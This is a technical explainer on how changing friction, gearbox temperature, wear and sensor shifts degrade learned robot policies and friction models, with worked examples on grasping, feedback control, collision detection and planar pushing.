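# How changing friction, contact, human intervention and wear break robots trained under nominal conditions

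## What changes when a robot leaves its training conditions

A learned robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations, by trial and error in simulation, or both. Some robots also use a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the command sent. Both the policy and the model are learned from data from a particular machine in particular conditions, such as a certain gearbox temperature, a certain tabletop and new rubber fingertips. Roboticists call these the nominal conditions. In use, the gearbox may warm up, the fingertips may wear smooth, or someone may spill oil on the table, but the policy still issues the commands that suited the old conditions.

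Most of the problems involve distribution shift, non-stationarity or both. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Non-stationarity is change over time in the rules that link state, command and outcome, or in what the robot observes. A robot that trains in a simulator with slightly wrong friction and then spends a year on one unchanging floor has a distribution shift but no non-stationarity. Non-stationarity can be easy to miss. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed robots and other systems should go on learning, gives the example of an industrial arm that repeats one task. The problem looks unchanging even as wear accumulates in the joints and the arm's accuracy drifts.

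### One equation and three kinds of change

Let x(t) be the state of the robot and its surroundings at time step t (joint angles, speeds, the positions of objects) and u(t) the command. Let ψ(t) collect the physical quantities that affect the outcome and that nobody measures directly, such as friction, payload and motor strength. Then

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), ψ(t)).

F represents the physics and stays the same, but the hidden parameter ψ may change. A dynamics model fitted under nominal conditions approximates F with ψ fixed at one value, so when ψ changes, the rule that takes state and command to next state is no longer the one the model was fitted to. The robot also receives only an observation of the state, z(t) = O(x(t)), made up of camera images and joint readings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division into a transition function and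 an observation function to describe how simulators differ from real machines.

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning by trial and error, shows that a decision process whose dynamics or rewards change over time can always be rewritten as a fixed process with a changing, unobserved variable. Some controllers for two-legged robots apply this idea. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), they estimate inertia, contact stiffness and sensor bias from a short stretch of recent motion and pass the estimates to the policy.

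In the simplest kind of failure, ψ stays fixed and the machine is unchanged, but the robot reaches states that its training data never covered. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens to a policy that copies demonstrations. A small error takes the arm slightly off the demonstrated path. The policy has no example to copy there, so its next command is a little worse and the arm drifts further. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same.

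When ψ changes, the robot can fail even in states where its model had thousands of training examples, because the same joint angles and command now lead to a different next state. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) classes this as concept shift. Its example is a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until the predictions of its learned dynamics model become dangerously inaccurate.

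Sensor readings can also change while the state and the physics stay the same. If someone knocks a camera mount by two degrees, a cup one metre away appears 3.5 cm from its actual position.

A simple laboratory check can tell these apart. The experimenter returns the robot to a state from its training data, repeats the recorded command, and measures everything with an independent instrument. If the robot's own reading of the starting state disagrees with the instrument, the sensor has changed and needs recalibration. If the reading is right but the outcome differs from the record, ψ has changed and the model needs to be refitted or adapted. If both match the record, the failure probably came from states that the data never covered, and the remedy is more demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly notes that worn pads and shifted camera mounts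 need different repairs.

The check is harder in the field because the robot estimates its state with the same sensors that are in doubt. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) lists among its method's limitations that the learning procedure can misclassify sensor noise as changed dynamics and then update the policy in the wrong direction.

Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues use the term broadly and treat covariate shift as one type. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it more narrowly. They split one step of interaction into five components: the initial state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward. A shift occurs only when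 the rule that generates one of these components changes. They treat a gap in the training data under unchanged rules as a consequence of learning, not a shift. In their example, obstacles that move one cell per step change the scene without causing a shift, because the rule stays constant. The transition dynamics shift if the obstacles start moving two cells per step.

The definition depends on what the state includes. For example, a gearbox warms according to fixed physical laws, so the warming counts as a shift only if the state leaves out temperature, as it might when the robot has no temperature sensor. The broad use of the term is more practical for a working robot, because the operator sees performance drop before learning which rule, if any, has changed.

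### Friction and the friction cone

Legs, grippers and gearboxes all depend on friction, which a robot can seldom measure before it affects the robot's motion. The standard approximation is Coulomb's law. When two surfaces press together with a normal force N, perpendicular to the contact, friction supplies a tangential force of at most μN along the contact, where μ is the friction coefficient. The surfaces stick until holding them in place would take more force than that, and then they slide.

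The forces that a contact can transmit fill a cone around the perpendicular to the contact surface, called the friction cone. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026), a study of robots that open the doors of unsecured furniture, gives the cone's half-angle as arctan μ, where μ is the friction coefficient. The half-angle is about 27 degrees for μ = 0.5 and 14 degrees for μ = 0.25. In the formulation of *A Splitting Architecture for Exact Reduced Coulomb Friction* (2026), the contact sticks when the force is strictly inside the cone and slides when the force is on the cone's surface, where friction is at its limit.

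Suppose a gripper holds a 1 kg object between two fingertips, each pressing with 12 N, the force that worked in training. The object weighs 9.8 N, so friction at each fingertip must support 4.9 N. With new rubber, the friction coefficient μ is 0.5 and each fingertip can support up to 6 N. Wear then lowers μ to 0.42, which reduces the limit to 5.04 N, still enough to hold the object. A further small drop to 0.40 reduces the limit to 4.8 N, and the object falls.

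A force sensor in the fingertip would have given no warning. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) notes that while a contact sticks, Coulomb's law leaves the friction force undetermined within the cone. The load determines the force, so the sensor would have read 4.9 N throughout. That reading shows that μ is at least 4.9/12, or about 0.41, but not how much higher it is.

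The size of a physical change is therefore a poor guide to the size of the failure. Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap as the difference in how well a given policy does in the two. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, but with the worn fingertip, a small physical change caused a large drop in performance.

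Coulomb's law is a simplification, because real materials deform under pressure and friction varies with sliding speed. Friction is also harder to calculate with several contacts, because sliding, spinning and tipping all depend on the same available friction. *Trading Transparency for Stability* points out that a single limit on force doesn't account for this.

### What feedback corrects and what it leaves

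Most robots do not execute a long plan blindly. A feedback controller measures the remaining error and commands a correction in proportion to it. Let e(t) be the distance in centimetres between a gripper and its target, g the fraction of the error that one correction removes, and b a constant push per step, for instance from a payload that nobody told the controller about. Then

e(t+1) = (1 − g)e(t) + b.

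Under nominal conditions g = 1 and b = 0, and an error of 10 cm vanishes in one step. If the motor weakens until each command produces half the intended motion, the gain g drops to 0.5 and the error shrinks to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 cm. The robot still reaches its target, so although someone watching would notice a sluggish arm, a success rate measured with a generous time limit would hardly change. If each command instead produces twice the intended motion, g = 2 and the gripper never settles, swinging between 10 cm on one side of the target and 10 cm on the other.

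A constant disturbance, by contrast, leaves a lasting error. If each correction removes a fraction g of the error e while the disturbance adds b, the error stops changing when e = (1 − g)e + b, which gives e = b/g. With b = 1 cm, the gripper ends up 1 cm off at full motor strength (g = 1) and 2 cm off at half strength (g = 0.5), however many corrections it makes. An error of 2 cm hardly matters when dropping a ball into a bucket, but it prevents the robot from plugging in a cable.

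*Physical AI* explains the lasting error with a robot on a slope. A proportional controller produces force only in response to error, so some error has to remain to hold the robot against gravity. The usual fix, integral action, adds a second correction proportional to the sum of all past errors. The sum grows until the error reaches zero, and then supplies the holding force. Gammelli and colleagues teach this as the integral term of the common PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. A learned policy that computes each command from the current image alone resembles the proportional controller in this respect, because it stores no such sum.

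Integral action does not help against a faulty sensor. If a displaced camera adds a constant c to every measured error, the controller drives e + c to zero and the true error settles at −c, whatever the value of g. Neither feedback nor integral action will pick up an object that has already slipped out of the gripper. Feedback can reduce the effect of a weak motor to a slower response, but it removes only part of the error from a constant push and none of the error from a sensor offset.

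Two further remedies are common in robot learning. Domain randomization means training a policy under many randomly varied conditions, such as different friction coefficients, so that it depends less on any one of them. Test-time adaptation means changing a policy, or the commands it sends, during use and without new labelled data; *RoboAda* (2026) does this for a frozen policy under physical changes that its cameras cannot detect. Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that success under randomized conditions does not show how well a policy copes with change. A policy may do well in each of many fixed environments and still fail when one changes into another partway through a task.

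### Four axes for sorting a change

Four properties of a change do most to determine how a robot fails and what can be done about it.

| Axis | Possible values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change enters | Joint, contact surface, sensor, task or person | Worn gear teeth; a wet floor; a knocked camera; a new type of plug; a colleague who moves the cup |
| How it unfolds | Step, trend, cycle, or change within one episode | A replaced gripper; slow wear; a gearbox that cools every night; a push in mid-grasp |
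| Whether sensors show it before the robot acts | Yes or no | A visible puddle; a weight inside a closed box |
| Whether the robot's own use causes it | Yes, no or partly | Motor heat; a change of floor; a person who reacts to the robot |

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time-out.

None of these axes is new, but published schemes divide them differently. For where a change enters, *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robust learning methods, lists dynamics, observation, action, reward, latency and semantic shifts, while Aljalbout and colleagues list dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. The same worn gear can fall into different categories. Aljalbout and colleagues discuss wear under dynamics, whereas *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) places backlash (play between gear teeth), stiction (the extra friction that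 holds a joint still until it starts to move) and variable friction in gears and bearings under actuation. In the scheme of Wibowo and colleagues, a weak motor could count as a changed policy implementation or as changed dynamics, depending on whether one records the action before or after the motor. Naming the physical part avoids this ambiguity and shows a technician where to look. People need a separate category because they respond to what the robot does and may deliberately help it. Aljalbout and colleagues instead treat human behaviour as part of the dynamics that simulators get wrong.

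Two surveys classify these changes differently. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) sorts them by remedy, separating monitoring during deployment from preparation before it. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by their effect on a policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the written instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. Changes in friction, mass and temperature count as hidden behavioural changes because an expert must adjust to them but they are not visible in the images. This classification helps identify gaps in testing. Of the fifteen earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy studies the paper compares, only two vary an object's hidden properties. The classification is less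 useful for fixing failures, because it puts a slippery carrot and a heavy one in the same category.

The most settled vocabulary is for how conditions change over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) describes a changing world as a series of decision processes, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes smooth change, where the rules can change only by a limited amount in a given time, from piecewise change, where they stay constant and then change abruptly. In *ARCADE*, Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) describe gradual drifts, transient fluctuations and abrupt shifts in a robot's dynamics, and Run and Ding add recurring and periodic change.

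How long old data stay useful depends on how conditions change. After a step change, old data mislead. Under a trend, recent data deserve more weight. Under a cycle, last night's measurements from a cold gearbox become correct again in the morning. Yadav and colleagues' method accumulates evidence while conditions seem continuous and discounts past evidence once it detects a shift.

Change within one episode overlaps with these shapes, since a push in mid-grasp is also a step. It has its own entry because the robot has no pause between attempts in which to recalibrate. Standard tests used to leave this out. LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many robustness tests build, is usually run under conditions close to those of training, and many policies now score near the maximum. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds static shifts, which are fixed before an episode starts, and runtime shifts,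 which occur during it.

Run and Ding rank changes by how observable they are, from those marked by an explicit signal to those that several explanations fit equally well. For a robot, the main practical distinction is whether a change alters any sensor reading before the robot moves. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which it does not. At first, 70 per cent of episodes begin with the agent on the left, and the camera shows its side correctly. Later, only 30 per cent begin there, but the camera image is mirrored, so an agent on the right appears on the left. The agent still appears on the left in 70 per cent of first images, so those images alone cannot show that the starting positions and the camera have both changed. Once the agent moves, the mirrored motion can reveal the change. A weight inside a closed box is an everyday example. The camera image is the same as for an empty box,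 but when the arm starts to lift, the robot can detect the weight through proprioception, its measurement of its own joint positions, speeds and torques.

The last axis comes from *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which calls a change passive if it is independent of the agent's actions, active if it depends on them, and hybrid if both occur. Theory often assumes passive change. For example, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets rewards and transitions vary over time, but independently of the policy. Wear violates that assumption in both gearboxes and soft robots. *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems* (2025) found that a soft robot's material fatigued with use over three thousand cycles. Batteries violate the assumption within minutes. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that voltage drops under load and reduces the torque a motor can deliver, so hard acceleration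 weakens the robot just when it needs the strength.

A controller that compensates for a weak joint by commanding more torque can heat the joint and wear it out faster. This effect cannot appear in a test where the experimenter scripts the drift in advance, because the joint then degrades on the same schedule whatever the controller does.

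## Friction in a gearbox that warms up and wears

An industrial robot's joint contains a motor and a gearbox, which turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Friction in the gearbox uses up part of the motor's torque. The robot's own motion changes how much torque is lost, by warming the lubricant over a morning and wearing the gears over years. Cameras don't show these changes in friction.

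The robot's controller uses a model of this friction to add the torque that friction will absorb, so that the arm keeps to its path. It also uses the model to predict the torque a motion should need, and treats any difference from the measured motor torque as a push from outside. Both the added torque and the estimate of outside pushes will be wrong if an engineer fits the model on a warm robot and the robot then starts cold.

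### The Stribeck curve

Coulomb's law, in which sliding friction does not depend on speed, is too simple for a lubricated gearbox. Engineers use the Stribeck curve instead. In the form that Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) give in *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression*, the friction torque at joint speed ω is

τ(ω) = sgn(ω) · [F_c + (F_s − F_c) · exp(−|ω/v_s|^δ)] + F_v · ω,

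where sgn(ω) is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of motion.

F_s is static friction, the torque needed to start the joint moving. F_c is Coulomb friction, the constant part that remains once the surfaces slide. The exponential describes the fall from F_s to F_c, where v_s sets the speed at which it happens and δ sets how sharply. F_v · ω is viscous friction, the drag of the lubricant, which grows with speed.

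With F_s = 10 N·m, F_c = 6 N·m, v_s = 0.1 rad/s, δ = 1 and F_v = 5 N·m per rad/s, the joint needs 10 N·m to start moving. Friction then falls to about 7.5 N·m at 0.2 rad/s because the motion draws lubricant between the surfaces and separates them. It rises to 11 N·m at 1 rad/s as viscous drag increases.

Temperature acts mainly through the lubricant, which thins as it warms. In *On the Inclusion of Temperature in the Friction Model of Industrial Robots*, Simoni, Beschi and colleagues (2017) recorded the friction curve of a Comau arm every four minutes as it worked continuously after a long rest. As the joint warmed, friction fell at most speeds but rose below roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the maximum speed. They attribute this to the thinner lubricant, which creates less drag at high speed but is less effective at keeping the surfaces apart at low speed. In their fit for one joint, the exponential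 term grew by about 2.8 per cent of its reference value for each degree of warming, while the rest of the curve shrank by about 1.4 per cent. However, on a robot the group had tested earlier, warming lowered friction at every speed.

Load presses the gearbox's moving parts together harder, so it mostly raises the friction terms that come from contact between surfaces. Madsen's *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots* therefore makes Coulomb friction depend on the load torque. Wear also adds friction, because it roughens surfaces and puts metal particles into the lubricant, so it can change the friction curve in much the same way as a heavier load. At first, though, wear can lower friction if it loosens parts that the manufacturer assembled under pressure.

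### How long a cold joint takes to warm up

Friction changes greatly as a robot warms up each day. *Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* (2021) describes tests on two 27 kg EFORT arms of the same model. On four different days, the experimenters started each robot in the morning after at least eight hours of rest and ran it for about two hours. In one joint, cold friction was up to 70 per cent higher than the final value, and the estimates settled after about an hour and a half. The fitted masses and moments of inertia also drifted slightly during warm-up. Warming does not change an arm's mass, and the study attributes the drift to errors in the model, which caused the fitting procedure to count some of the friction as mass.

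*Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a temperature difference of 50 K changed the friction parameters by 40 to 60 per cent. It also cites a position error of 0.441 mm at the tool of an ABB IRB 2400 caused by temperature changes, and an angular error of 0.0006 degrees per kelvin in a single joint of another robot. These two errors are consistent, since 30 K of warming at that rate turns a joint by 0.018 degrees, which moves a tool 1.5 m away by almost half a millimetre. An error of that size could matter for drilling or inspection, though not for stacking boxes.

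Standard industrial robots have no temperature sensor in the gearbox, so Bauer and colleagues tried to estimate the lubricant's temperature from other measurements. They tested one cycloidal gearbox, in which an off-centre shaft rolls a lobed disc around a ring of pins. It had a reduction ratio of 185:1 and represented the base joint of a heavy-payload robot. They placed one temperature sensor in the lubricant, one on the housing and one in the surrounding air. To collect the data for fitting their model, they left the gearbox idle for more than 12 hours, then ran it at a constant speed until the lubricant warmed from about 20 °C to 50 °C.

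Their model has two temperatures, T_L for the lubricant and T_H for the steel housing. Friction heats the lubricant with power P, the friction torque times the motor speed. The lubricant passes heat to the housing, and the housing passes it to the air at temperature T_E:

C_L · dT_L/dt = P − K_LH (T_L − T_H)

C_H · dT_H/dt = K_LH (T_L − T_H) − K_HE (T_H − T_E).

The C terms are heat capacities (the energy needed to warm each part by one degree), and the K terms measure how easily heat flows from one part to the next. The average fitted values were C_L = 168.6 J/K, C_H = 95.8 J/K, K_LH = 0.2132 W/K and K_HE = 0.0661 W/K.

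These four numbers determine how fast the joint warms. With constant heating, the distance of each temperature from its final value is a sum of two decaying exponentials, whose rates r are the solutions of

r² − [K_LH/C_L + (K_LH + K_HE)/C_H] r + K_LH K_HE/(C_L C_H) = 0.

With the fitted values this becomes r² − 0.00418 r + 8.72 × 10⁻⁷ = 0, and the rates are 0.00396 and 0.00022 per second. Their inverses are the time constants, about 4 minutes and 76 minutes. Only ratios of the parameters enter the calculation, so a constant scale error in the measured heating power would cancel out.

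The short time constant describes how quickly the lubricant becomes warmer than the housing. In the Stuttgart measurement at the highest speed, the lubricant heated exponentially for about four minutes, after which the housing warmed with it, staying a nearly constant 10 K cooler. The long time constant describes how quickly the whole gearbox warms relative to the room. It is less certain because the fitted value of K_HE varied by a factor of two between runs, and that variation alone gives a range of about one to two hours.

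If such a robot starts work at 7:00, it completes about 63 per cent of the slow part of its warm-up by 8:15 and 95 per cent by about 10:45. A friction calibration at 7:05 measures a joint whose lubricant has begun to warm but whose housing is still almost cold, so it is out of date within the hour. The joint loses about a third of its accumulated warmth during a half-hour break and practically all of it overnight. In reality the temperature levels off somewhat sooner, because friction falls as the lubricant warms and so produces less heat. Smaller joints can also warm up faster, as those of the EFORT arms did.

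When Bauer and colleagues ran the heat model by itself from a correct starting temperature, it estimated the lubricant temperature with a mean error of 0.8 K. They also built two observers, which are estimators that keep correcting the model with a live measurement, in this case the housing temperature. The observers did slightly worse, with a mean error of 1.3 K and a maximum of 3.8 K, but they corrected a wrong starting temperature faster. In one test, the lubricant was at 40 °C and the estimates began at 30 °C. After 13 minutes, the plain model was still off by 5 K, and the observers were off by 3.1 and 3.4 K.

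The plain model may therefore be enough for a robot that rests every night, since everything in the joint starts at room temperature. An observer is more useful for a robot that someone switches off at lunch and restarts at an unknown temperature. If a 50 K change in temperature changes friction by 40 to 60 per cent, roughly evenly over that range, an error of 1.3 K corresponds to about 1 to 1.6 per cent of friction, which is much smaller than the error from ignoring temperature.

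The gearbox carried no load in any of the tests, so the model does not yet include the extra heat from load-dependent friction. The model also fitted idle periods poorly. When the motor stopped, the measured lubricant temperature dropped faster than cooling could explain. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the grease, which motion spreads around the gearbox, collected at the bottom, so the sensor was no longer measuring its temperature.

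### Telling a cold morning from a worn gear

Friction looks like a convenient sign of wear because every robot already records its motor torque. Robot owners need such a sign. According to *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, a thesis by André Carvalho Bittencourt, they service their machines on a schedule or after a breakdown, with little regard for the machines' condition.

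Bittencourt and Patrik Axelsson studied friction at constant speeds during accelerated wear tests, which compress years of use into a much shorter period of hard running. Changes in temperature and load altered friction more than wear did.

A fixed friction threshold is therefore a poor alarm for wear. Suppose a technician sets the alarm to go off when friction is 30 per cent above its normal warm value. A joint like the one in the EFORT tests, which starts up to 70 per cent above that value, will set it off every morning. If the technician raises the threshold to 80 per cent to stop the false alarms, the alarm will miss a worn gear that adds 40 per cent once the joint is warm. Checking only after two hours of work helps, but a cold workshop or a heavier tool will still change the reading.

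A better method is to measure friction at two speeds, because temperature and wear change the Stribeck curve differently. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that 10 K of cooling lowers friction by 2 N·m at a slow speed and raises it by 10 N·m at a fast one, while one unit of wear raises it by 6 N·m at the slow speed and 4 N·m at the fast one. A technician who measures only at the fast speed and finds an extra 14 N·m cannot tell how much comes from cooling and how much from wear. If friction at the slow speed is also 4 N·m higher, the joint is 10 K colder and has one unit of wear. If it is 2.8 N·m lower, the joint is 14 K colder and has not worn.

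Real measurements contain noise, and load is a third unknown. Bittencourt and Axelsson therefore fitted a friction model with speed, load, temperature and wear as inputs. Their estimator uses friction measurements at several constant speeds to find the wear level that makes those measurements most probable, allowing for uncertainty about temperature and load. It represents wear as a single number. The patent text in PatSnap's *Condition Monitoring Of An Industrial Robot* defines wear similarly, with zero for a new robot and a value above a set threshold indicating a fault.

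The choice of speeds matters because the second measurement in the example would add nothing if cooling and wear changed friction in the same proportion at both speeds. Bittencourt and Axelsson chose their speeds by calculating the best accuracy that any unbiased estimator could reach with a given set.

They tested the estimator in simulation and in three case studies on real data. LINK-SIC's *Past Work*, an account by the Linköping research centre that ran the project, reports that the method proved reliable in tests on data from the robot maker ABB, and that its wear estimate was a very good measure of the gearbox's condition. The centre was assessing its own project's method. The method also takes considerable effort, because someone has to run robots under heavy load until they wear out to establish how each type of joint responds to wear.

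LINK-SIC also developed a method that needs no friction model. Many robots repeat the same cycle all day, so software can compare the distribution of motor torques in today's cycles with that from when the robot was new. A growing distance between the two suggests wear. But a cold joint also changes the torques, so the comparison works best between cycles at similar temperatures and with the same load.

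Another approach is to estimate the temperature separately, which the Stuttgart heat model could do, and treat any remaining change in friction as wear. Bauer and colleagues describe an earlier study that took this approach with a small oil-filled gearbox between about 22 and 32 °C. With the Stuttgart model, the temperature and wear estimates would not be fully independent, because the model calculates heating power from a friction curve. A worn gear produces more friction, and so more heat, than the curve for a new gear predicts. Without a housing sensor, the estimated temperature would then be too low. In a joint whose friction falls with temperature, this error raises the predicted friction and hides part of the wear.

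### What a wrong friction value does to the robot

If a controller adds too little torque to compensate for friction, the arm falls behind its path. Feedback corrects much of this error, but friction, unlike the constant push considered earlier, changes sign whenever the joint reverses. If integral action has built up 10 N·m to overcome friction in one direction, that torque pushes the wrong way just after the reversal and takes time to unwind. The largest errors therefore tend to come at corners and turning points. If the controller adds too much torque, the arm runs ahead of its path, and at low speed it may start to oscillate.

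The effect on the estimate of outside forces is more direct. Let R be the torque that it takes to move the arm and hold it against gravity, F the true friction, and E the torque from any outside push, positive when it helps the motion. The motor then has to supply

M = R + F − E.

A robot without force sensors knows M from the motor current and calculates R from the arm's masses and motion. If its friction model predicts F̂ instead of F, its estimate of the outside torque is

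Ê = R + F̂ − M = E + (F̂ − F).

The whole friction error ends up in the estimate. In *Learning-Based Adaption of Robotic Friction Models*, Scholl, Iskandar and colleagues (2023) rearrange the equation of motion in the same way, which is why they treat an accurate friction model as a condition for safe work near people.

Suppose friction is 20 N·m in a warm joint and 34 N·m in a cold one, and the robot stops when it estimates an outside torque of more than 10 N·m in either direction. If its friction model was fitted on the warm joint, the robot estimates −14 N·m at a cold start with nothing touching the arm, and stops as if it had hit an obstacle. If the model was fitted on the cold joint, the estimate is 14 N·m too high once the joint warms up. A collision that resists the motion with 20 N·m then registers as −6 N·m, and the robot keeps going. An operator will notice the false stops within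 minutes but may not discover a missed collision until someone gets hurt.

A constant error is also harmful in jobs that depend on a steady force. In the example, an error of 14 N·m corresponds to 20 N at the end of a 0.7 m arm, which can be as much force as a polishing robot is supposed to apply. *On the use of a temperature based friction model* (2017) compared this kind of sensorless force estimate with readings from a load cell, which measures force directly, during a polishing task. It reports that the estimate was effective and that including temperature in the friction model improved it. Iskandar and Wolf (2019), in *Dynamic friction model with thermal and load dependency*, included temperature and load in a model of a strain-wave gear, a compact type common in lightweight arms, and used the model to compensate for friction and estimate external torque.

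### Learned friction models

Neural networks can fit friction more closely than a standard curve, but they too become inaccurate outside the conditions they were trained on. Scholl and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict friction from a joint's speed and gravity load, using simple movements in which friction was the same in both directions. Its predictions became poor when the joint reversed, several joints moved at once or the load varied.

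Their remedy was to keep the first network and train a second one on its errors. The second network needed less than a minute of data, from a single movement out and back. This was too little to learn how friction depends on speed, so its only inputs were the gravity load and the direction of motion, and the first network supplied the rest. On movements with external loads, which the training data did not include, the two networks together had errors roughly 60 to 70 per cent lower than those of a conventional friction model.

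The correction in this design depends on direction but not on speed, so it can raise or lower the whole friction curve, as a change in Coulomb friction does. But warming mainly changes how steeply friction rises with speed, so a correction learned from one slow movement on a cold morning could be wrong for a fast one.

In 2025, Scholl and colleagues applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to measurements from two joints of a KUKA arm. For one joint, the standard Stribeck curve had an average error of 0.737 N·m. Fitting a separate curve for each direction reduced the error to 0.134 N·m, and the best formula from the search reduced it to 0.033 N·m. Most of the improvement came from dropping the assumption that friction is the same in both directions. Formulas are also easier to check than neural networks. When the researchers allowed division, one of the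 programs produced formulas that fitted every measurement but went to infinity between them, which the researchers could see from the formulas themselves. The published formulas don't include temperature, however, so even a precise fit can be wrong once the gearbox warms up or cools down.

### Adapting friction during work, and the danger of contact

A controller can compensate for drifting friction by updating its friction estimate while the robot works. Madsen did this for lightweight arms and reports an 84 per cent improvement in torque prediction and a 20 per cent improvement in tracking error. Tracking probably improved less because feedback was already removing much of the error. An estimate of outside force has no such feedback to correct it, so it should gain more from better torque prediction than tracking does.

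The main hazard is contact. In its simplest form, the adaptation moves the friction estimate a fraction γ of the way towards whatever torque the rest of the model cannot explain:

F̂ ← F̂ + γ (M − R − F̂).

In free motion, M − R equals the true friction F, so the estimate converges to F. When something outside pushes on the arm, M − R equals F − E, so the estimate converges to F − E instead.

For example, suppose a joint with 20 N·m of friction begins to polish a surface that resists the motion with 8 N·m. The friction estimate climbs from 20 towards 28 N·m. After ten updates with γ = 0.1, 5.2 N·m of the contact torque has been counted as friction, and the estimated contact torque has fallen to 2.8 N·m. A force controller that relies on this estimate presses harder to make up the apparent loss. When the tool leaves the surface, the controller still applies up to 8 N·m too much torque, and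 the arm lurches forward. The collision detector is also less sensitive by the same amount until the estimate recovers.

Bagge Carlson, Robertsson and Johansson (2015), in *Modeling and Identification of Position and Temperature Dependent Friction Phenomena*, conclude that when outside forces act on the arm, adaptation must either pause or use an accurate model of those forces. Acceleration causes a similar problem because any error in the arm's assumed mass then looks like friction. They point out that many programs, such as those that move the arm as fast as possible, have no period of constant speed in which to adapt.

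Pausing the friction estimate during contact works only if the robot can detect the contact. Without a force sensor, it does so using an estimate that itself depends on the friction model. A touch too light to detect therefore distorts the friction estimate. Simoni and colleagues add that the joint keeps warming during long contact, so the paused estimate becomes wrong. By the Stuttgart time constants, an hour of uninterrupted polishing from a cold start would cover more than half of the slow warm-up.

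A heat model avoids much of this because it calculates the change in friction from how much the joint has moved, rather than from the unexplained torque. Simoni and colleagues' version needs only a measurement of the room temperature. Bagge Carlson and colleagues leave out temperature and instead add a term to the usual friction curve that grows with the energy lost to friction and decays when the joint rests. Both models can keep running while the tool presses against a surface, but the pressing adds friction and heat that a model fitted without load does not account for.

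A heat model with fixed parameters cannot track wear. Because warming takes hours and wear takes months or years, the heat model can handle the daily cycle while a much slower adaptation tracks wear, using only data from movements in which the arm is certain to touch nothing. The simplest way to get this data is to run a short test every few days, moving the warm joint in free air at several constant speeds, which takes a little production time.

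## Friction under a box pushed across a table

Robots push objects that are too large, too heavy or too tightly packed to grasp. Friction in a gearbox mainly changes how much torque a motion needs, but friction under a pushed box can also change where the box goes. The box touches both the robot's fingertip and the table, and a camera cannot measure friction at either contact.

Most research concerns planar pushing, in which the box slides flat on a surface without tipping. Researchers usually also assume that the box moves slowly enough for inertia to be negligible, so the box stops as soon as the push stops. *Let's Push Things Forward* (Stüber, Zito and Stolkin, 2019), a survey of robot pushing, calls this the quasi-static assumption.

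### How a pushed box turns and a fingertip slips

A sliding box turns about some point in the plane, which is infinitely far away if the box moves straight. The point's position depends on how the box's weight is spread over the table, because the parts that press harder meet more friction. A box with a slightly warped base, for example, might rest on three small patches. Stüber and colleagues note that this pressure distribution is generally unknown, so the friction forces are too.

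The direction in which the box will turn is easier to predict. It depends on the centre of friction, the point through which the table's resistance acts when the box slides without turning. Matthew Mason's voting theorem, from the 1980s, uses three lines through the fingertip: the fingertip's direction of motion and the two edges of the friction cone. The box turns in the direction that pushes along at least two of these lines would turn it about the centre of friction. How fast it turns still depends on the pressure.

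The fingertip may also slip along the side of the box. Suppose a planned motion needs a force 20 degrees from the normal, the line perpendicular to the side. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, the friction cone extends 26.6 degrees either side of the normal, so the fingertip sticks and the box follows the plan. At 0.25, the cone extends only 14.0 degrees, so the fingertip slips and the box receives a force 14 degrees from the normal instead of 20. The fingertip starts to slip when the coefficient falls below tan 20°, or 0.364. Wear that lowers the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.37 therefore doesn't change the motion, but a further drop to 0.36 makes the fingertip slip.

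These angles describe the force, and the hand usually moves in a different direction. *Demonstration-guided Optimal Control for Long-term Non-prehensile Planar Manipulation* (2022) gives a formula for the motion cone, the range of hand directions for which the fingertip sticks. For a push at the middle of one side, it simplifies to

tan(largest angle) = μ(1 + p²/c²),

where μ is the friction coefficient at the fingertip, p is the distance from that side to the centre of the box, and c is the largest friction torque the table can exert divided by the largest friction force.

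For a square box 9 cm wide with even pressure, p is 4.5 cm and c is about 3.4 cm. The hand can then move at up to about 54 degrees from the normal without slipping if μ is 0.5, and up to 34 degrees if μ is 0.25. To produce a force at 20 degrees from the normal, the hand has to move at about 45 degrees. If μ is 0.5, the fingertip sticks and the box initially turns about 8 degrees for each centimetre the hand advances along the normal. If μ is 0.25, the fingertip slides 3 mm along the side over the same distance, and the box turns only about 5 degrees.

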